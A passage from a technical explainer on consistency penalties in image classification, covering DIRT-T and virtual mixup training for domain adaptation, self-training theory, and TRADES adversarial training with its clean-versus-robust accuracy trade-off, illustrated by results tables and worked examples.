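2. Train the student on target images with the loss above for 5,000 updates, or 500 when the target is MNIST or MNIST-M.
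3. Replace the teacher with the current student and repeat.

The teacher term is necessary because the target losses alone have the same degenerate minimum as before, and DIRT-T no longer has source labels or alignment to counteract it. A small change to a network's parameters can change its predictions a lot, so a small learning rate is not enough to prevent this. The KL term limits the change in predictions directly, so the procedure approximates natural gradient descent, which measures each step by its effect on the model's output.

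Shu and colleagues removed the term to test it. In adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, accuracy still rose at first but dropped sharply whenever the predictions moved far from the previous ones. In adaptation from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, where the groups are less distinct, accuracy fell immediately.

The teacher's predictions also work as soft pseudo-labels. The student mostly matches them but can deviate where that makes its predictions more confident and stable. If most of the labels in a group are right, these deviations tend to correct the wrong ones.

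### What each part added

The ablation measured accuracy on unperturbed target images. Shu and colleagues first normalised each colour channel in each image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removed differences in overall brightness and contrast.

| Source → target | No adaptation | Alignment alone | VADA without VAT | VADA | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
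| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9% | 60.6% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 86.2% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.3% | not run |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% |

MNIST-M is MNIST with random patches of colour photographs blended into the digits.

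VAT raised VADA's accuracy on six of the seven tasks, by between 0.8 and 11.4 points. The largest gain was from SVHN to MNIST, but VAT affected the final model's accuracy on that task less than this gain suggests. DIRT-T reached 96.3% with no VAT in either stage, and 99.4% with VAT in the second stage only. Handwritten digits form clear groups, so refinement could compensate for a poor initial model. It could not do so from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy was 68.6% with no VAT, 69.8% with VAT only in the second stage, and 76.5% with VAT in both.

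Image normalisation mattered more than VAT on this task. Without normalisation, DIRT-T reached only 54.5%, although part of that drop may come from leaving out the entropy term during VADA.

On the CIFAR-10 to STL-10 task, VAT lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 78.3%. With about 7,200 test images, each figure has a standard error of around half a point, so this drop could be chance. But Mao, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, saw a similar drop on the same task, from 82.0% to 81.3%, when they added VAT to their own method. Shu and colleagues have no DIRT-T result for STL-10 because they considered its training set too small to estimate the entropy reliably.

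VADA's target losses improved accuracy without alignment in a test of recognising activities, such as walking or falling, from their effect on Wi-Fi signals. The labelled signals came from one room and the unlabelled signals from another. Accuracy was 35.7% without adaptation, 38.0% with alignment and 53.0% with VADA with its alignment weight set to zero. DIRT-T did not improve accuracy further, apparently because VADA had already moved the boundary into gaps in the target data.

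None of these results is fully unsupervised, because Shu and colleagues tuned the weights for each task on 1,000 labelled target images. For SVHN, those labels would have been more useful as training data. Miyato and colleagues' semi-supervised VAT reached about 94% accuracy on SVHN with 1,000 labels and no MNIST images, compared with 76.5% for DIRT-T. The networks differed, but probably not enough to explain a gap of almost 18 points.

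VAT makes predictions more stable against the perturbations it finds, but Shu and colleagues did not attack any of their models, so their experiments do not measure robust accuracy. The section on ARTUDA covers methods that researchers tested with attacks on target images.

### The space between training images

Mao and colleagues object that VAT and entropy minimisation act only at the training images and close to them, so the classifier can still change abruptly elsewhere. Their method, virtual mixup training (VMT), adds a penalty on blends of two images. It draws a random fraction a between 0 and 1 and computes

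$$L_m=\mathrm{KL}\big(a\,p(x_i)+(1-a)\,p(x_j)\ \|\ p(a\,x_i+(1-a)\,x_j)\big)$$

If the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 for one photograph and 0.2 for another, VMT trains it to give 0.55 for an equal blend of the two. Predictions then change gradually along the line between the photographs. When the photographs belong to different groups, this favours a boundary near the middle of the gap between the groups.

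Blending probabilities was unstable. In two of ten runs from MNIST to SVHN without image normalisation, the model's accuracy fell below 20% after refinement. Mao and colleagues got more stable results by blending the logits, the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. In the example, this changes the target for the blend from 0.55 to 0.60. They argue that confident predictions have most probabilities close to zero, so blending these values gives the model little to learn from, while the logits still differ.

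On the MNIST-to-SVHN task with normalised images, replacing VAT with VMT raised accuracy from 73.3% to 82.6%, and using both gave 85.2%. VMT did better than VAT on all six tasks tested, and 1,000 training steps took about 100 seconds instead of 140. After refinement with DIRT-T, the combined method reached 95.1% on MNIST-to-SVHN, compared with 96.5% for a network of the same design trained on SVHN's own labels.

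The comparison somewhat favours VMT. Mao and colleagues tried seven values of the target weight for these tasks, again using 1,000 labelled target images to choose, but copied the VAT results from the earlier paper, which tried two. For MNIST to SVHN they chose a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.01 in VADA. They report that VADA collapses at the larger weight, so part of VMT's benefit may be that it tolerates stronger target losses.

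Researchers still use the cluster assumption for domain adaptation. *SuperCM* (Singh, Boubekki and colleagues, 2025) enforces it with an explicit clustering module instead of a consistency penalty. Each cluster's centre is a running average of labelled source features, so the cluster has a class label from the start. The paper reports gains of up to 10 points over DANN.

### When stability corrects wrong predictions

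DIRT-T corrects many errors without any labels, even though a consistency penalty contains no information about which class is correct. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give conditions under which such correction is guaranteed. In their setting, a source classifier assigns a pseudo-label to every target image, and a new classifier then fits these pseudo-labels while keeping its predictions stable under small changes to the image. DIRT-T is similar, except that its pseudo-labels are soft and are updated during training.

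The theory allows each image to change by up to a distance r, and two images are neighbours if these changes can turn them into the same image. Without other transformations, neighbours are at most 2r apart. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V that contains at most a share a of the class obeys

$$P(\text{neighbourhood of }V)\ \ge\ \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\}$$

With c = 4, any 5% of the truck photographs must have a neighbourhood that covers at least 20% of all the truck photographs. Expansion therefore rules out a small group of truck photographs with no neighbours among the rest. It is a stricter version of the idea that the images of a class form a connected group.

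Wei and colleagues also assume that classes are well separated, so that a small change alters the true class of fewer than a share μ of images. The pseudo-labels must be wrong for less than a third of the images in every class. If ā is the largest share of wrong labels in any class, sets of up to that size must expand by a factor above 3. Taking c as the smaller of this factor and 1/ā, the error of the best new classifier is at most

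$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{pseudo-labels})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Suppose 20% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong and the expansion factor c is 4. The error bound is then 2/3 × 20% + 8/3 × μ, or about 13.3% + 2.67μ. If μ is 1%, the error falls from 20% to at most 16%. Increasing c lowers the bound only a little more, because c can't exceed 1/0.2 = 5, where the bound is 10% + 2.5μ. At c = 3, the bound is 20% + 3μ, which is no better than the pseudo-labels' 20% error.

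We can illustrate the proof with the same numbers. We set μ to zero and consider only perfectly stable classifiers. Suppose a new classifier repeats all the pseudo-labeller's mistakes, which cover 8% of the images.

- By expansion, these images have a neighbourhood that covers at least 32% of all images, counting only neighbours of the same true class.
- At most 20% of all images have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 12% are neighbours with correct ones.
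- A stable classifier must give neighbours the same label, so it also gets these 12% wrong and disagrees with their pseudo-labels.
- It corrects the other 12% of wrong pseudo-labels, which means that it disagrees with those too.

The classifier therefore disagrees with at least 24% of the pseudo-labels. The true classifier is just as stable and disagrees with only 20%, so it would have a lower training loss. The same argument rules out any classifier that repeats the pseudo-labels' mistakes on more than 6.7% of the data. A classifier that repeats them on exactly 6.7% corrects the other 13.3%. Its total disagreement with the pseudo-labels can be at most 20%, so it can make new mistakes on at most 6.7% of the data. Its total error is then at most 13.3%, as in the bound.

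The theorem describes the best classifier under an exact penalty that counts changed predictions, whereas VAT penalises changes in probability and only approximates the worst perturbation. Expansion applies to all possible images of a class, not just the training set. In Wei and colleagues' example with bell-shaped classes in many dimensions, no two training images are close enough to be neighbours. Corrections therefore have to pass through images the network never saw, so its stability must generalise to the space between training images, which VMT is designed to control.

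Wei and colleagues looked for such connecting images by searching a generative model's possible outputs for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. The neighbours they found were much closer to the misclassified images than anything in a training set of 100,000 generated images. This suggests that connecting images exist, at least among generated images.

The theorem also depends on the size of the perturbation. In the bell-shaped example, the basic radius gives an expansion factor of 1.5, which is too small for the theorem to apply. Tripling the radius raises the factor to 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. A perturbation small enough for a realistic attack may therefore be too small to spread correct labels through a class, even if training with it improves robustness.

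Another of their theorems shows that stability alone can recover the classes without labels, provided that expansion holds for sets of up to half of each class, with any factor above 1, and the classifier uses every class often enough. Stability doesn't determine which group is trucks, for example, so the pseudo-labels are used to match the groups to class names.

### Labels that spread from source to target

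In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) take the class labels from the source images instead, so their theory allows the source classifier to be wrong on every target image. They consider subpopulation shift, where the domains contain different varieties of the same classes, such as poodles in the source and labradors in the target. The theory pairs each source group with a target group of the same class and requires small image changes to connect the two. A classifier that agrees with the source classifier on poodles, and whose predictions stay the same under small changes throughout the combined group, must then also label the labradors as dogs.

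The source classifier must still favour the right class in each source group, by a margin γ over every other class. If r now denotes the largest ratio between a group's share of the target and its share of the source, target error is at most

$$\max\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\right)\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}$$

With two classes and a source classifier that is right on 80% of every source group, γ is 0.6. If each group is equally common in both domains and c is at least 2, the bound is 40μ. The bound is 4% when μ is 0.1%, but a useless 40% when μ is 1%. Wei and colleagues' bound allows more overlap between classes, but it still includes part of the pseudo-labels' error when μ is zero.

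Small changes cannot realistically connect the domains in raw pixels, because a synthetic truck and a photographed one differ too much, so Cai and colleagues also allow the connection to exist between learned features. They tested the idea on ENTITY-30, a benchmark in which source and target contain different subclasses of the same broad classes, starting from features that self-supervised training had already clustered. Target accuracy was 56.7% without adaptation, 61.0% with DANN, 64.0% with the best alignment method they tried and 72.6% with FixMatch. FixMatch's consistency comes from heavy image alterations rather than adversarial perturbations, so the result is stronger evidence for spreading labels than for VAT.

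The advantage was smaller when the domains differed mainly in style. On Office-Home, adding FixMatch after alignment raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%. Cai and colleagues suggest that alignment removes differences in style and brings the groups close enough for labels to spread. This makes alignment useful in VADA, even though it can fail when used alone.

### A group that starts with the wrong label

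Suppose the photographs form two equal groups, trucks and buses, with a wide gap between them. The source classifier labels all the buses correctly but labels 70% of the trucks as buses, so 35% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A stable classifier must give each group a single label. The correct classifier's output differs from the pseudo-labels on 35% of the photographs, while the output of a classifier that labels everything a bus differs on only 15%. Training with a strong consistency penalty therefore favours the second classifier, and the error rises from 35% to 50%.

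If the source classifier had called only 20% of the trucks buses, the correct classifier would disagree with 10% of the pseudo-labels and the all-bus classifier with 40%. Training would then correct every mistake. In this example, the outcome changes when half of the trucks are mislabelled. The theorem's limit of a third is stricter because it also covers less favourable arrangements of the mistakes.

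Even with small steps, DIRT-T can still move the boundary away from the correct gap. Suppose the trucks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 along one direction, and the buses are far to the right. A boundary 0.52 to the left of the trucks' centre leaves 70% of the trucks on the bus side. With a perturbation size of 0.1, about 7.0% of the trucks are close enough to the boundary for a perturbation to change their label. To reach the gap on the right, the boundary would have to cross the centre, where this share rises to 8.0%. If the boundary instead moves left to 1.5 below the centre, the share falls to 2.6%, but 93% of the trucks are then on the wrong side. Each small step therefore lowers the penalty by moving left. The teacher term slows this movement but does not reverse it, because the teacher makes the same mistakes.

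At the end, the model classifies every truck as a bus with high confidence. No perturbation of size 0.1 changes any prediction, so robust accuracy and clean accuracy are both 50%.

Results from Mao and colleagues seem to show this kind of failure. In ten runs from MNIST to SVHN without normalised images, five reached a final accuracy between 95.1% and 95.9%, and the other five between 76.6% and 83.6%. The gap of 12 to 19 points is about the size expected if the model had mislabelled whole groups of images, covering one or two of the ten digits. Runs that were more accurate before refinement generally finished with higher accuracy.

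However, VADA can still work when the initial classifier is poor. With normalised images, the unadapted MNIST classifier was wrong on 59.1% of SVHN images, far beyond the theorem's limit, yet VADA reached 73.3% accuracy. With ten classes, the correct label can be the most common one in a group even when most labels are wrong. If 41% are right and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong digit gets less than 7% of the labels. Alignment can also improve the predictions before each group's label becomes fixed. By the time DIRT-T began, 26.7% of predictions were wrong. That average is within the theorem's limit, but the theorem requires the error rate for each digit to be within it.

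Checking which predictions are stable might reveal such failures without target labels. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested how well stability identifies correct predictions. They applied six mild changes to each image, including slight rotation, blur and noise, and combined the stability of the label and of the confidence into one score. On pretrained convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, this score ranked a correct prediction above an incorrect one 81.9% of the time. The model's ordinary confidence did so 87.6% of the time and needed no altered images. Stability was more informative than confidence for images with added noise and for detecting images that an attacker had altered.

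On a set of retinal scans, the same kind of network kept its label under more than 90% of the changes but classified only about 63% of the scans correctly. Correcting for the different class proportions in the training and test scans closed about 40% of this gap.

Kalita and Singh found that, among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones no better than chance. Entropy minimisation pushes target predictions towards that level of confidence, so a stability check would probably miss a group of trucks that VADA had confidently labelled as buses. Kalita and Singh's results do not show whether VAT raises accuracy, because they did not train their models for consistency and they measured stability under fixed, mild changes instead of worst-case ones.

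## TRADES: how the penalty trades clean accuracy for robustness

VAT and VADA use the consistency penalty to raise accuracy. TRADES uses almost the same penalty to make a classifier resist attack, and usually lowers its accuracy in the process. Zhang and colleagues designed it for ordinary supervised learning, where every training image has a label and the test images come from the same distribution. For an image x with label y, the loss is

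$$-\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image, and the second is the consistency penalty multiplied by a weight β. Only the first term needs the label, so the penalty can also use unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues write the penalty with cross-entropy, while later papers such as *SORA* (2026) write it with KL divergence. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which the perturbation doesn't affect, so the same perturbation maximizes both.

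The penalty comes from splitting robust error into clean error and the share of predictions that are correct but that an attack can flip. Zhang and colleagues bound the second part by the share of all predictions, correct or not, that an attack can flip, which can be measured without labels. They then replace the count of flips with a smooth loss that gradient descent can minimise. They prove that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every data distribution, but their bound can still be loose for a particular one. In their test on handwritten 1s and 3s, one model had a measured robust error of 0.57%, while the bound was about 1.24%.

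### The attack inside the training loop

For CIFAR-10, a training step runs as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to each image, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the clean image, as in VAT.
2. Take ten gradient steps that increase the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions. Each step changes every pixel value by 0.007, and no value may end up more than 0.031 (about 8/255) from the original.
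3. Update the network's parameters on both terms of the loss.

VAT estimates the worst direction very close to the clean image and then moves the full distance in that direction, so it relies on a second-order approximation. TRADES recomputes the gradient after every step and can follow the network's curvature, so its attack is stronger but needs more computation. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

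VAT holds the clean prediction constant and pulls only the perturbed prediction towards it, while the TRADES update changes both. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed copy. With β = 6, the KL penalty pushes the perturbed logit up with a gradient of 1.8, but it also pushes the clean logit down with a gradient of 0.97. The labelled loss pushes the clean logit up with a gradient of only 0.1. Raising one prediction usually raises the other because the same parameters produce both, but part of the penalty's effect is to make the clean prediction less confident.

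Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that penalises the change in prediction under random Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% accuracy under PGD. Random noise improved accuracy somewhat in Miyato and colleagues' experiments, but it is practically useless as a defence.

### What the weight does

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten penalty weights. They attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. The last column shows the share of images that the model classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it.

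| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct but flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 44.13% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 42.94% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

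As the penalty weight increases, each further point of robustness requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. In the last step, from 4 to 5, the share of images that are classified correctly but can be flipped by an attack falls by 1.57 points, but clean error rises by 1.18, so robust accuracy rises by only 0.39 points.

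How much clean accuracy falls also depends on the task. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 91.09% to 95.65%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. Without a defence, the same network had 95.29% clean accuracy. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, which uses only the labelled loss on perturbed images, had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% under PGD, so TRADES at weight 1 was better on both measures. Researchers who use TRADES as a baseline still usually set the weight to 6, as in *SORA*.

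Increasing the PGD attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy with a penalty weight of 6 only from 56.61% to 56.43%. AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.08% by finding errors that the longer PGD attack had missed.

The results at low weights may be even less reliable. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 and looked for gradient masking. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients and should normally be the weaker attack. With the batch size and learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, all ten runs at weight 1 and all ten at weight 3 were masked, but only one of ten at weight 6 was.

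Two of their networks differed only in the random seed. Their robust accuracy was 24.4% and 28.7% under PGD, but 20.3% and 10.4% under AutoAttack, so the network that looked more robust under PGD was about half as robust as the other. Li and colleagues think this happens because TRADES trains against perturbations that maximise the difference between two predictions. The network can end up with gradients that make such perturbations hard to find, even though they still exist. This gradient masking was less common on CIFAR-10, so the results in the table above may be accurate, but PGD alone isn't enough to confirm them.

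### Where TRADES stands now

On RobustBench in April 2026, TRADES ranked 67th of 99 CIFAR-10 entries, with 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The leading model had 93.68% and 73.71%, but it uses a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images, whereas TRADES used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The best entry with the same network as TRADES and no additional images had 85.32% and 58.04%, so better training methods alone account for about 5 points of robust accuracy, compared with the leader's advantage of almost 21 points.

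On CIFAR-100, RobustBench had a leading model with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, also trained with synthetic images.

Comparing robust models only with each other doesn't show how much clean accuracy they give up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. When both models used exactly the same network, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was half as large. Many of the robust models had extra training images, so the gap would probably be larger with equal data.

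Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS does this and had 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 94.78% of the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard, but it needs two large networks, including a robust one trained on 50 million synthetic images.

### Two problems where accuracy and robustness conflict

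The trade-off could come from the data or from weaknesses in current training methods. Zhang and colleagues' striped line, described in the first section, shows that it can come from the data. When the stripes are as wide as the budget ε, a perfectly accurate classifier has zero robust accuracy, while a constant classifier has 50% clean and robust accuracy. TRADES approaches the accurate classifier as the weight on its robustness term falls towards zero, and the constant classifier as the weight grows without limit.

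This conflict exists because the stripes are narrow. If they were 10ε wide, an attacker could flip predictions only for points within ε of an edge, which make up a fifth of the line. The accurate classifier would then have 80% robust accuracy, and no other classifier could do better. For stripes at least 4ε wide, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a different conflict between accuracy and robustness, using one stable feature and many weak ones. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. The stable feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at η for one class and −η for the other.

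With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature identifies the class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. To reach the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak features.

An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from one class's centre to the other's. A classifier that uses only their average then falls to 0.13% accuracy. The same attack barely changes the stable feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

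No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this problem:

- The stable feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four-fifths of this 5% right, by following the weak features instead.
- An attacker can take an input whose stable feature is right and shift its weak features towards the other class. It then looks just like an input whose stable feature is wrong.
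- The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, but now this gives the wrong answer. It can withstand the attack on at most a fifth of the other 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

On this distribution, any classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%, and the two accuracies can be equal only if clean accuracy drops to 95%. More training data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself.

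### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets do not have this conflict between accuracy and robustness. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, perturbations can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. If images from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

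They measured the smallest infinity-norm distance between images of different classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Distance required (2ε) | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
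| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε after Yang and colleagues set aside a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with a smallest distance of 0.094 when 2ε is 0.062.

The proof constructs the classifier, which measures an image's distance to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. A clean image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2ε from every other. A perturbation of up to ε can raise the distance to its own class to at most ε and lower the others to no less than ε, so the true class remains the nearest, except for a possible tie when both distances equal ε.

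But constructing this classifier requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. Separation is also easy to satisfy under the infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel value. Two otherwise identical photographs would be 0.212 apart if a single pixel value differed by 54 on the 0–255 scale. The measurements show that the attacker's budget is too small to turn a known image of one class into a known image of another, but not that a network can learn the right boundary from 50,000 examples.

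Yang and colleagues point out that the problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues does not satisfy their condition. Its weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so the two classes overlap on those features, and its stable feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. This seems right for clean benchmarks with small perturbation budgets, if the samples represent the full distribution, but it may not hold where images are ambiguous or the budget is large.

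Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that an accurate and robust classifier might exist, but they argue that ordinary networks may still get part of their accuracy from weak features. Robust training stops a network from using these features, so its accuracy falls unless it finds stable features that work equally well. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether the loss is inevitable than about how trained networks behave.

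### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

Some networks are too small to satisfy both parts of the loss. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with TRADES at weight 6. The smaller one had 97.54% test accuracy, compared with 99.20% without a defence. Its accuracy on the training images was only 97.50%, so it had failed to fit even those. The larger one had 99.59% test accuracy, compared with 99.51% without a defence, and 98.73% accuracy under PGD attack.

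On CIFAR-10, with a penalty weight of 6, the network correctly classified 98.9% of training images when clean and about 91.2% under PGD. On test images, these figures were 84.5% and 48.6%. Without a defence, clean test accuracy was 93.8%. The network could fit the training set accurately and fairly robustly, but much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

Better generalisation can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES, randomly switching off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, with a penalty weight of 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, with a weight of 6, clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points and PGD accuracy by 3.7.

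More data should also help generalisation, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks, because it can improve the ordinary ones more. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With few labelled images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, probably because it kept the network from relying on accidental details. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training.

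The penalty can reduce accuracy because it keeps making predictions less sensitive to perturbations after this has stopped preventing errors. Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity as the change in a network's output relative to the size of the worst perturbation they could find. On Restricted ImageNet, raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 halved this sensitivity, but accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 82.28% to 82.13%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.75% to 88.92%.

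Optimisation may also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a constructed problem where finding an accurate and robust classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one, even though both exist. It is unclear whether this limits training on real images.

### Attempts to reduce the cost in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tried many ways to raise both clean and robust accuracy using the same labelled data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) lists methods that reweight the inputs, regularise the network's attention or redefine the labels, but still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

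In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the way adversarial training treats images close to the decision boundary. They found training images that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could flip. Shrinking or removing the perturbations of these images during training had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of all the other images made the network much less robust. Full-size perturbations of the boundary images therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

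Their method, RAAT, uses smaller perturbations for the boundary images and adds another consistency penalty. For this penalty, RAAT makes two altered versions of an image, such as differently cropped copies, and perturbs both adversarially. The penalty trains the network so that its prediction on a blend of the two perturbed versions matches the same blend of its predictions on the two versions before perturbation. VMT, from the previous section, also blends inputs and predictions, but it uses two different images and no attack.

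The CIFAR-10 results are averages of three runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a network to give matching predictions on perturbed copies of two altered versions of an image.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
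| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT had 4.0 points more clean accuracy than TRADES on the smaller network and 2.2 points more on the larger one, with about the same robust accuracy. Lowering the TRADES weight would not achieve this, because in Zhang and colleagues' table, going from 5 to 2 raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers robust accuracy by 2.4. RAAT's advantage over Cons-AT on the smaller network, however, is under 0.3 points on both measures, and the results varied by about as much between runs.

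Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a strong 2023 method, and tested the combination on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the combination had 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, compared with 82.27% and 50.75% for RPAT, a 2025 method, and 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone. On CIFAR-100, the combination had 56.92% clean and 28.08% robust accuracy, compared with 56.43% and 27.63% for RPAT.

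Another 2025 method, PIAT, had 56.04% clean and 26.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, while RAAT had 58.53% and 25.65%. Wang, Ye and colleagues rank RAAT higher because they average the two figures, which weights clean and robust accuracy equally. Someone who expected frequent attacks might prefer PIAT.

These improvements are small compared with the remaining loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, more than 9 points above RAAT's.

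## Adversarial training with unlabelled images in place of labels

Yang and colleagues found that TRADES networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. More training images should narrow this gap, and a consistency penalty can use them without labels. Two 2019 papers tested this idea independently, at about the same time as Zhai and colleagues: *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues.

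In their setting, the test images resemble the labelled training images, whereas in domain adaptation they resemble the unlabelled ones. The additional unlabelled images in their setting may or may not resemble the labelled and test images.

### Current predictions or fixed pseudo-labels

Uesato and colleagues call their method unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). It combines ordinary adversarial training on labelled images with one of two losses on unlabelled images, or both:

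$$L_{\text{online}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big),\qquad L_{\text{fixed}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x)\mid x+\delta\big)$$

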